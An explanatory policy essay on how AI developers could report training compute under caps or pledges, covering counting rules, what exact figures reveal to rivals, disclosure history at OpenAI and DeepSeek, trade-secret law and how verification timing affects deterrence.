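# Reporting AI training compute without giving away the exact figure: thresholds, ranges, delays and totals

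## What training compute is and how it is counted

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train an AI model. It is usually counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Large training runs now take 10^25 FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) or more. Several governments have set legal thresholds in FLOP, and some proposed agreements to slow AI development use it for their limits too. A developer that promises its rivals to stay under such a limit has to show them some evidence. The exact figure would be enough, but it would also reveal a good deal about how the developer works, and few developers publish it. A developer can reveal less in several ways, such as reporting only whether it passed a threshold or releasing the figure a year late.

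### How a training run uses compute

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts to improve the model's outputs. A training run is one continuous effort to train a model. It normally begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token (a short word or part of one) in trillions of tokens of text, and the software corrects the parameters after each batch of predictions. Post-training comes next. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

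*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the scale with the Nvidia A100, an older AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At full speed, one A100 performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would therefore occupy about 10,000 of these chips for a year, even with no idle time.

Developers have two ways of arriving at the total, and the European Commission (2025), in *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, accepts either. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieved:

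C = N × L × H × U

The other method starts from the model. For a standard dense language model, training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so with P parameters and D tokens

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The two estimates do not agree very well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, compared them for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. The study recommends that developers report both and take the geometric mean.

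### Why rivals want evidence about one another

Heim and Koessler explain why regulators chose compute. More of it generally makes a model more capable, a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it without seeing how the model works. They also considered it a crude proxy for risk, suitable as a first filter and little more. In a pledge, developers promise one another that no training run will exceed a set amount of compute. The number matters more in a pledge than in a filter because exceeding this cap is itself the breach. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or for ways to verify them. Four name a figure, and their outright caps range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP.

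Interest in such arrangements rose sharply in 2026. On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing AI development. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reported 1,224 signers and endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Experts told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that it appealed to government because a company that slows alone risks losing ground to less cautious rivals, so the companies want somebody neutral to verify that everyone is slowing. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the same problem. In June, Anthropic had already written, in a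 passage quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, that a real pause would need several well-resourced labs to stop together and would require that "each can verify that the others have actually stopped."

What a compute report should contain depends on who will read it. Rivals need the evidence most, but the developer also has the most to hide from them. An auditor can see the exact figure in confidence and vouch for a vaguer one. A government may be able to demand records and punish false ones. The public sees only what the developer publishes, but the public includes the developer's own staff, some of whom will know if a statement is false.

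Compute reports have four basic designs. With a threshold flag, the developer states only whether a run exceeded a given amount of compute. With a range report, the developer gives the band in which the figure falls. A delayed report gives the exact figure, but only after a fixed time or an event such as the model's release. Totals and shares hide the figures for single runs. An industry total combines several developers' compute into one sum, and a compute share is the percentage of one company's compute that went to one kind of work, reported without the company's total.

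### Choosing what to count

All four designs depend on a count of training compute, and people who have studied how to count it disagree on what to include. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI developers, gives its view in a 2024 *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) respond to it with a much stricter set of principles in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*. The Commission's guidelines and the study by Erben and colleagues are somewhere between the two in strictness.

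Developers train many versions of a model that they later abandon. The Forum leaves these out of the count, reasoning that nothing from them goes explicitly into the final model. The Commission likewise exempts experiments that produce only lessons for the researchers. Casper and colleagues object that a developer could classify large parts of its work as exempt, and they would count all the compute used in the work leading up to the finished system.

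This choice greatly affects how much compute is counted. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that the final runs behind released models accounted for 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. The gap in FLOP is probably smaller than the gap in spending, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, but it is still large. The strict rule also makes it hard to assign compute to a particular model, since one experiment may inform several later ones. Casper and colleagues concede that some of this ambiguity is unavoidable.

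**Synthetic data.** Much training text now comes from other models. Under the Commission's rule, developers count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, including data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Erben and colleagues lean against counting this compute, arguing that the data can serve any number of models and so its compute does not belong to any one of them. They acknowledge, however, that the EU's AI Act lists synthetic data generation as something to include.

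Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. Casper and colleagues regard it as the most serious loophole in the Forum's approach. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model known for its $6 million budget. Its developer had distilled it in part from another of its models, DeepSeek-R1, whose training the budget left out. They credited the Commission's draft guidelines with counting teachers, but the final guidelines exempt the teacher's own training. How much distillation weakens a pledge depends on what the pledge covers. A cap on every training run, whether or not the model is released, also applies to the run that produced a large teacher. But if developers report only on models they release, they can keep an enormous teacher in-house and never report it.

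**Reinforcement learning.** In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting pretraining alone. At the time, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of, so leaving it out made little difference to the total. That advice is now outdated. Erben and colleagues put post-training at about 20% of the compute budget for DeepSeek-R1. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, and got 18 months of improvement from post-training and more reinforcement learning. A developer that reported only pretraining would have reported no new compute over that period.

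A rule that includes reinforcement learning must also specify whether to count the model's practice attempts or only the parameter updates that follow. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, which used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to generate one move of self-play and about 10^11 FLOP to train on it. Counting only the updates would miss more than 99% of the compute. Erben and colleagues would include the attempts because they depend on the model's current state and have little value for training any other model.

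**Fine-tuning and model variants.** When ten products share one base model, a developer could report the base model's compute once or include it in the total for each product. The Forum suggests that developers report only the best variant of each base model in a fixed period, for example every six months. This reduces paperwork, but under a pledge it would leave other variants unreported for half a year. A developer could also get around a cap on single runs by training up to the limit, stopping, and starting again from the result, unless the rule adds the stages together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, sets a limit of 10^24 FLOP for training and a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of models that existed before the treaty took effect.

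Combined models are similarly hard to count. If a developer joins ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one, the total is 10^26 FLOP under the Commission's rule. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP, though they admit that a developer could hide compute this way.

**Number formats.** Chips can work with 32-, 16- or 8-bit numbers, and each halving roughly doubles the operations they perform per second. The Forum and the Commission both count every operation equally, whatever its format. Erben and colleagues support this by observing that a model trained in 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with the same FLOP in 16-bit. The format still matters when checking the figure from hardware records, because an auditor who assumes the 16-bit speed for a run in 8-bit numbers will get about half the true total.

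None of these rules covers inference, which means running a finished model for users, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds no duty attached to it in any existing legal regime. The paper gives the example of a capability that would need 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10^24 in a model that samples many answers or reasons at length. Even the strictest count of training compute would leave out the extra inference compute that the second model uses.

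### One model, three totals

A hypothetical example shows how much the total can depend on the counting rules. A developer pretrains a model of 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 6 × 10^25 FLOP by the formula above. It adds reinforcement learning and fine-tuning. It also trains a smaller in-house model for mathematics, uses that model to generate training examples, and discards most of them. The developer abandons one branch of the main model after it goes wrong. To save memory, the chips recalculate some intermediate results instead of storing them. The table lists the compute for each item in units of 10^26 FLOP.

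| Compute spent on | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Writing private synthetic data, including rejects | – | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Training the teacher | – | – | 0.07 |
| Abandoned branch | – | – | 0.08 |
| Recalculation to save memory | – | – | 0.05 |
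| **Total** | **0.80** | **0.90** | **1.10** |

The Forum's brief does not mention synthetic data, so a developer following it could reasonably leave that line out. If the developer had promised to stay under 10^26 FLOP, it could honestly report that it used four-fifths of that allowance by the Forum's count, or that it exceeded the cap by the count of Casper and colleagues.

Permitted errors make it even harder to tell which side of a threshold a run falls on. The Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, so a run of 1.05 × 10^26 could be reported as just under the cap. The Commission allows an error of 30% around the reported estimate, so a reported 0.90 could mean anything from 0.63 to 1.17.

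The exact counting method does not seem critical for a regulator's first filter. Heim and Koessler took this view of the method because the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, and Erben and colleagues similarly point out that legal thresholds work on the scale of powers of ten. The method matters more under a cap, because developers have a strong incentive to train close to the limit, where a dispute over 30% of the compute decides whether there has been a breach. Rivals who sign a pledge therefore need to settle the counting rule and the tolerance in its text, before any of them has a run to defend.

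Casper and colleagues also want developers to file an itemised account, with the calculation for each activity and a reason for each exemption. They favour exempting work that only reduces risks to society, but Erben and colleagues advise against this because safety techniques often make models more capable too. Any use of this exemption would therefore need particularly close reading. An auditor could use the itemised account to work out the total under any of the three rules. It would also show a rival how the developer divides its effort between pretraining, reinforcement learning and data, which is a good reason to give it only to the auditor.

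## Working out what an exact figure would tell a rival

A single total reveals less than an itemised account, but a rival can combine it with other facts. Anyone who pays for access to a model can time its answers, see its price and test its abilities. A rival who also has the exact compute figure can estimate how much data went into the model and how efficient the developer's methods are. A series of figures also gives clues about the developer's plans.

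### From compute to training data

The rival starts from the rule that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, usually written as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) derived the 6 in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by counting operations. When a model processes a token, it multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a sum, which takes two operations per parameter, or 2N. The software then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, or 6ND for a run on D tokens. The formula ignores some of the work of relating tokens to one another, but this is a small share of the total unless the model reads very long passages. Researchers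 still use the formula, and *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) applies it to calculate how many tokens each model should see.

Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, to process each token. For these models, N has to be the number of active parameters. DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active (DeepSeek, 2024). Using the total as N would overstate the compute 18-fold.

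A rival that knows C and N can turn the formula round:

D ≈ C / 6N

Developers of closed models rarely publish the parameter count, N, but large models tend to run more slowly and cost more to serve, so speed and price allow a rough estimate. According to The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate*, the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had about 200 billion parameters. The model produced 100 to 150 tokens per second and cost $10 per million tokens. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, Epoch AI guessed about 400 billion for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced around 60 tokens per second at $15 per million. That guess could easily be well off, because Epoch AI had to assume Anthropic's markup.

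Suppose that speed and price suggest 2 × 10^11 active parameters and the developer reports 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Then

D ≈ 5 × 10^25 / (6 × 2 × 10^11) ≈ 4.2 × 10^13

or about 42 trillion tokens. If the developer had said only "between 10^25 and 10^26", the answer could be anything from 8 to 83 trillion.

A rival can learn from the token count roughly how much text the developer has collected or generated, counting reused text each time, and how the developer chose to divide its compute between model size and training data. A common rule of thumb, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is that about 20 tokens per parameter gives the best model for a fixed amount of training compute. The developer in the example used about 210, so it evidently accepted a less efficient training run to get a smaller model that is cheaper to serve.

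Even with an exact compute figure, a rival's estimate of the token count depends on their estimate of N, the number of active parameters. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that parameters and tokens trade off directly for a given amount of compute. If the true N could be half or double the estimate, the exact figure is consistent with 21 to 83 trillion tokens, and the compute range with about 4 to 170 trillion.

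OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which accompanied two models that anyone can download, gives the larger model's active parameters (5.1 billion) and training time (2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips), but describes the data only as "trillions of tokens". An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit numbers and twice that in 8-bit. Epoch AI's guide to its methods, *Estimation*, says that large training runs typically achieve 30–50% of peak speed. These numbers imply between 2.3 × 10^24 and 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP, or roughly 75 to 250 trillion tokens. The true count would be lower if some of the hours went on reinforcement learning, but it was still probably several times the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used for V3. That estimate is more specific than OpenAI's own description of the data.

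A rival's estimate also depends on the counting rule. The earlier hypothetical model, with 500 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, had a total of 0.8 × 10^26 FLOP under the Frontier Model Forum's rule and 1.1 × 10^26 under the rule of Casper and colleagues. A rival that simply divided the total by 6N would get 27 trillion tokens in the first case and 37 trillion in the second. The broader rule, which makes a cap harder to evade, also makes it harder to work out the token count from the total.

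### How reinforcement learning blurs the calculation

The formula works best when nearly all the compute went into pretraining. This was true of DeepSeek-V3, whose post-training took 5,000 of its 2.788 million chip-hours, or 0.2%. Reinforcement learning uses compute on practice attempts instead of new text, and a rival who sees only the total cannot tell how much of it reinforcement learning used. In the example above, the estimate of 42 trillion tokens falls to 33 trillion if reinforcement learning took a fifth of the compute, and to 21 trillion if it took half.

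The share has grown quickly. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how OpenAI scaled up pretraining about a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4, and how leading developers have since turned to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that post-training techniques from around September 2024 let developers cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. It also cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months, though Epoch AI did not expect that pace to last much more than a year.

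Compute spent this way is also a weaker guide to how capable the model is. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford, using OpenAI's published results, found that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times as much compute to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. A very large total might therefore reflect a huge dataset, or a long stretch of reinforcement learning that didn't improve the model much.

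A developer loses this protection if it reports the stages separately, as the Chinese developer MiniMax did for its M1 model. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the reinforcement learning stage alone as three weeks on 512 chips, or about 258,000 chip-hours. A pledge to publish one total would reveal less than a pledge to publish a total for each stage.

### Efficiency and plans

A rival can also estimate a developer's efficiency by comparing the compute figure with the model's test scores. Epoch AI's method for estimating undisclosed compute uses models whose compute is known to fit a curve of scores against compute for each of many tests. The curves show how much compute a model with a given score would normally need, and if the developer publishes the real figure, a rival can compare the two. Suppose the curves suggest 2 × 10^26 FLOP for the model in the example, which actually used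 5 × 10^25. The developer then used a quarter of the compute typical for those scores. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, assumes that compute efficiency improves about fourfold a year, and on that assumption the developer is about a year ahead of the typical model on the curve.

The rival would learn that a useful technique exists and roughly how much it helps, but not what it is. That could be enough to justify a research programme or some expensive hiring. A developer with a poor ratio has a different reason to withhold the figure, since investors and customers can also calculate the ratio.

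These estimates are fragile, however. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, doubling the compute used to train a language model reduces its prediction error by only about 3%. A small mistake in measuring ability therefore leads to a large mistake in the compute that the curve predicts. Distillation, heavy reinforcement learning and training aimed at particular tests can also raise a score without the kind of efficiency gain that the rival is looking for.

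A series of compute figures over time reveals more than a single figure. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had probably used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had published neither number. From this it inferred that OpenAI, under pressure from competitors, had pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and would probably return to larger runs later. With exact figures, a rival could draw such inferences with much less guesswork.

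A rival could also compare each run with the developer's stock of chips. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes a researcher at Epoch AI who estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 chips at the start of one year, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 of them. From a report of such a run, rivals could infer that OpenAI had tied up at least two-fifths of its chips, probably for months, leaving fewer for serving customers and running experiments. If the reported figure stayed flat while the stock of chips tripled, rivals would look for what else the developer was doing with the new chips.

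### What outsiders already know

An exact figure reveals only what rivals could not already work out, and that varies a great deal between models. Epoch AI grades each of its compute estimates by how close it should be to the true figure, with 90% confidence. "Confident" estimates should be within a factor of 3, "likely" ones within a factor of 10, and "speculative" ones within a factor of 31.

If the true figure is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, an estimate within a factor of 31 in either direction could fall anywhere from 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27, so an exact report would remove nearly a thousandfold of uncertainty. Even a report of "between 10^25 and 10^26" would remove most of it. If the model already has a "confident" estimate, the interval is only ninefold wide, and a rival would learn almost nothing from a tenfold range.

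Outsiders know least about the newest models. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, reports that about half of the models in Epoch AI's data have no compute estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year. None of the leading models on her timeline has a figure from its own developer. These are also the models that a pledge would cover.

Rivals probably know more than Epoch AI does, because they hire one another's staff, buy from the same suppliers and can compare with their own training runs. Secrets also tend to leak. Epoch AI grades its GPT-4 estimate as speculative because it depends on second-hand reports, but those reports are quite specific. Transformer cites leaked data that SemiAnalysis interpreted as about 25,000 A100 chips running for 90 to 100 days. At 30–50% of peak speed, that comes to between 1.8 × 10^25 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If the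 leak is accurate, a rival would now learn very little from an exact figure for GPT-4.

### OpenAI's refusal and DeepSeek's disclosure

OpenAI published such details until March 2023, when its *GPT-4 Technical Report* left out the model's size, hardware, training compute, data and training method. The company cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". The report included a graph of how GPT-4's prediction error fell with compute, but rescaled the compute axis so that GPT-4's own compute was 1. OpenAI also said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

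Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says...*, that the secrecy was mainly meant to stop commercial rivals from replicating the model quickly. He said safety would become a reason later, as models became capable of serious harm. OpenAI did not offer a rough figure either. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), an entry in the university's transparency index, gave GPT-4 zero on disclosure of training data size, although an answer to one significant figure would have earned the point.

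DeepSeek, by contrast, reported in December 2024 that pretraining V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, extending the model to longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the total of 2.788 million hours cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek said this left out earlier research and experiments.

DeepSeek did not publish a FLOP figure, but readers could calculate one. By the formula, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens take 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Dividing this by the pretraining hours gives about 3.4 × 10^14 useful operations per second for each chip, so rivals could see how efficiently DeepSeek was running its hardware. The detail also let outsiders check the numbers against one another. The scaling formulas in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted 2.9 × 10^24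 FLOP and about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the FLOP figure above and the hours DeepSeek reported. A developer that publishes only a compute total reveals less, but outsiders then have nothing to check it against.

DeepSeek was clearly efficient, but on rough numbers its $5.6 million was not far from the general trend. Many readers took the figure as evidence of a breakthrough in cost. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models, compares it with estimates of $50–100 million for GPT-4 and calls V3 significantly more cost-efficient. On those figures, V3 was between 9 and 18 times cheaper, but it also came out 21 months later. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, as tmychow assumes, the same performance should have become about 11 times cheaper in that time.

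The stock market did not react strongly until after DeepSeek released a second model, R1, on January 20, 2025. R1 has the same number of parameters as V3, but DeepSeek trained it to reason at length, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day, erasing nearly $600 billion of the company's value, as investors worried that AI developers would need fewer chips. The compute figures had already been public for a month without causing a comparable fall. Investors probably took notice because of R1 and the popularity of DeepSeek's app, and then worried about the $5.6 million figure, even though it was the cost of V3.

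At least one rival read the V3 report differently. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in late January that V3 was the real innovation of the two and that Anthropic had taken notice of it in December. He argued that its cost fitted the existing trend and, for comparison, disclosed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

This episode is an imperfect test of how much a rival can learn from a compute figure, because DeepSeek also published V3's parameters and described its training methods in detail, including how it trained with 8-bit numbers. A competitor would have learned much more from those than from the chip-hours. The episode is better evidence of how the public may misread an exact figure, by overlooking the research behind a run or attributing the run's cost to another model.

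### Trade secrets and the case for publishing

US law gives developers some support for keeping the figure secret. In *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem*, Hattingh (2025) explains that almost any information can be a trade secret if a company keeps it secret and the secrecy has commercial value, and he lists compute as an example. He examined bills in New York, California, Michigan and Illinois that would require developers to publish their safety protocols. As drafted in September 2025, all four let a developer redact whatever it considered necessary to protect its trade secrets, and none set up a process for contesting the redactions. Three let state officials ask for the full version but did not say what the officials could do with it.

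Hattingh accepts that AI companies have valuable secrets, but he worries that these provisions might make secrecy harder to undo later. The US Constitution requires compensation when the government takes private property. The Supreme Court applied this to trade secrets in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, holding that a regulator could not publish data that a company had submitted under a promise of confidentiality. If a state lets developers redact freely now, they could have a stronger claim to expect the same treatment in future. Hattingh proposes barring developers from redacting information the public needs to understand catastrophic risks, and letting the state attorney general challenge redactions.

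A pledge between companies avoids the constitutional problem because developers would be disclosing by choice. But once a developer publishes an exact figure, it permanently stops being a trade secret. Publishing only a range, or whether the figure exceeds a threshold, keeps the exact number protected.

In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, a December 7 article for the research site Our World in Data, Bachler (2026), Hannah Ritchie and Esteban Ortiz-Ospina make the case for publishing exact figures now. They argue that AI has improved because developers use more compute and have better know-how. Compute depends on chip factories, power plants and grid connections, which take years to build, while know-how has no such limits. If most progress has come from compute, shortages may eventually slow it down. If most has come from know-how, AI could improve very quickly and leave governments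 little time to react. Nobody can tell how much each has contributed without knowing how much compute the leading models used.

They also argue that publication would be easy. Developers already have the numbers (Ritchie says regulators require them to), and both Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have called for more openness. The day after the article appeared, Digital Journal's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026) reported that both companies were releasing data about the pace of their models for the first time, but in different units. One of Ritchie's readers raised a similar difficulty with compute, commenting that companies would count FLOP in different ways, so their figures would not be comparable. Developers would need to agree on a counting rule before publishing, so they could not publish as soon as the article suggests, but that is not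 much of a reason to abandon the idea.

A bigger difficulty is that the public and the rival want the same information. An exact figure shows how much ability a developer gets from each unit of compute. This helps the public separate compute from know-how, but it also reveals the efficiency lead that the developer wants to hide. Their needs differ mainly in detail and timing. The public needs the trend across the industry, which somewhat old figures or totals for several developers could show, while a rival gains most from the figure for one developer's latest run.

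## Deciding what a report has to prove

A compute report can serve three purposes for the members of a pledge. It can warn them of a breach while they still have time to respond. It can deter breaches, because a developer that expects to be exposed later has less reason to cheat. It can also show everyone how fast training compute is growing. These purposes require different reports. A warning has to come quickly, even if it contains hardly any detail. Tracking growth requires actual figures, which can be a year old.

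### Early warning, deterrence and the pace of training

For early warning, a yes-or-no answer is enough if it comes in time. A developer running 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. If developers reported once a quarter whether they had passed that amount, rivals might not hear of a breach for nearly three months. A useful warning would have to come before the run starts, or when it passes some lower amount of compute.

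How long a country has to respond to a rival's cheating depends on how far ahead it is. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have agreed to pause AI development, with one of them six months ahead. If the follower secretly resumes, the leader has to find out and restart before the follower catches up. Catching up takes 12 months at the start of the pause, but because both countries keep adding chips, it takes 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 after two. If the follower starts cheating a year into the pause and the leader finds out ten months later, the follower has already overtaken it, although ten months would have been soon enough at the start. The exact numbers depend on Gan's assumptions, but any pledge that lets chip stocks grow has the same problem, so a reporting deadline that is short enough in the first year may be too long by the third.

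Deterrence is less demanding. In Gan's example, a country gets a payoff of 2.5 from cooperating, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 1.0 from one that its rival discovers in time. If the probability of discovery is p, cheating pays 1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) on average, so a p of about 32% makes it no better than cooperating, and any higher p makes it worse. But at 32%, about 68% of the countries that cheated anyway would succeed. A reporting system could therefore deter a rival that calculates correctly, but often fail to detect in time one that miscalculates or values the lead more than others assume.

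In Gan's model, the discovery of a breach counts only if it comes in time, because the punishment is that the other side restarts. Companies might also face lawsuits, lost contracts or government penalties long after a breach, so a figure published a year late could still deter them. It would not deter a developer that expected its secret run to let it escape those penalties.

Learning late what a rival is doing can also weaken a firm's incentive to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose internal progress becomes visible only when they deploy it. The longer the lag, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival reacts, and the harder it is for the two to sustain a slower pace. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) describes an earlier model in which each firm learns after a random delay that the other has stopped. If the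 delays are very long, both firms may race forever. But shorter delays can also make things worse when the firms only partly trust each other, because each is then tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself. That temptation goes away once detection is fast enough.

The pace of training is the easiest thing to show without revealing exact figures. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends that companies disclose information about models they use only in-house, partly to show how fast internal progress is. To protect a company's strategy, the paper suggests giving some details to auditors and regulators first and publishing them after a short delay, or publishing only normalised or high-level summaries. Both approaches could show a trend, though neither would give rivals much warning of a breach.

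### A pledge stated in FLOP

The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute presented in 2026, is an example of a pledge stated in FLOP. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce its cap of 10^24 FLOP per training run. Runs between 10^22 FLOP and the cap would need the coalition's approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The cap is low by current standards. By the drafters' estimates, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b about 5 × 10^24, so both would have been illegal.

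The lower limit provides the early warning. At the speed assumed above, a cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, so a report after the fact would come too late to serve as a warning. The draft requires a country to report a run before it begins if the run will exceed 1% of the cap. It also bans unmonitored clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

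Even a perfect compute report would not prove that AI had stopped improving. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. After two years on that trend, a model trained at the cap would be as capable as one that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, and verifying those restrictions takes interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work.

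Under the draft, inspectors would receive the training code and data, along with the estimated FLOP, before a monitored run. The drafters accept that verification could leak sensitive information, because they consider the alternative a serious risk of human extinction. Companies making a voluntary pledge would probably want to reveal much less.

### What a report gives away: a running example

Suppose several developers have agreed to a cap of 10^26 FLOP, and a reader at one of them wants to know whether a rival's largest run exceeded it. Before any report, the reader's estimate has a median of 3 × 10^25 and a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude (a factor of about 3.2). If the estimate follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the true figure has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 9.5 × 10^24 and 9.5 × 10^25. The cap is slightly more than one standard deviation above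 the median, so the chance of a breach is about 15%.

One way to measure leakage is in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An unsurprising answer carries less information, and a surprising one carries more. If the possible reports have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the average leakage from a truthful report is

L = p₁ log₂(1/p₁) + p₂ log₂(1/p₂) + …

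If the rival reports only whether its training compute is above the threshold, "no" has a probability of 85% and carries 0.2 bits of information, while "yes" has a probability of 15% and carries 2.8 bits, so the average is about 0.6 bits. If it reports a tenfold band instead, the average is 1.2 bits. The probabilities are then about 17% for 10^24 to 10^25, 68% for 10^25 to 10^26 and 15% for 10^26 to 10^27, with almost no probability outside these bands. A figure to two significant digits carries about 7 bits, as much as picking one value out of 128 equally likely ones.

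Most of the leakage therefore comes from the exact figure. A "no" that the reader fully believes lowers the median estimate only from 3 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^25, which does little to help anyone work out the size of the rival's dataset.

However, bits do not measure how useful the information is. In the earlier example, a model's test scores suggested 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but it used 5 × 10^25. Rivals who see a truthful "no" learn that the developer used less than half the compute typical for those scores. A tenfold band narrows the share to between 5% and 50%, and the exact figure gives 25%. Even the flag reveals that the developer has an efficiency lead, though not its size. Developers with unusually efficient methods therefore have more to lose from a flag than the average of 0.6 bits suggests.

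How much a compute figure reveals also depends on what else the developer publishes. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) quotes Google's reason for withholding its training compute. Google said that "specific numbers of FLOPs, along with parameters" could give competitors an idea of its approach, given that the index also asks for the model's architecture and a summary of its training data. Google mainly objects to disclosing these details together, so a company that discloses little else has a weaker case for hiding a rounded total.

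There is also a 13% chance, almost as large as the chance of a breach, that the rival's run is within 30% of the cap. That is the European Commission's margin of error, and honest companies could disagree about whether a run that close exceeds the cap.

### How far to trust a "no"

The reader also has to consider that the rival might lie. Let v be the chance of a breach before the report, and d the probability that something prevents or exposes a false "no" before the reader relies on it. If every compliant developer answers "no", the chance of a breach after a "no" is

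v(1 − d) / (v(1 − d) + 1 − v)

It may help to imagine 1,000 rivals like the one in the example, 150 of which have broken the cap.

| d | False "no" answers that survive | True "no" answers | Chance of a breach after a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 850 | 15% |
| 0.5 | 75 | 850 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 15 | 850 | 1.7% |

If d is zero, the statement is no evidence that the developer kept the cap, because a developer that broke it would say the same thing. Getting the chance of a breach down to 1% would take a d of about 0.94. Inspections don't have to supply all of d, since some developers would refuse to lie and others would expect an employee to expose them.

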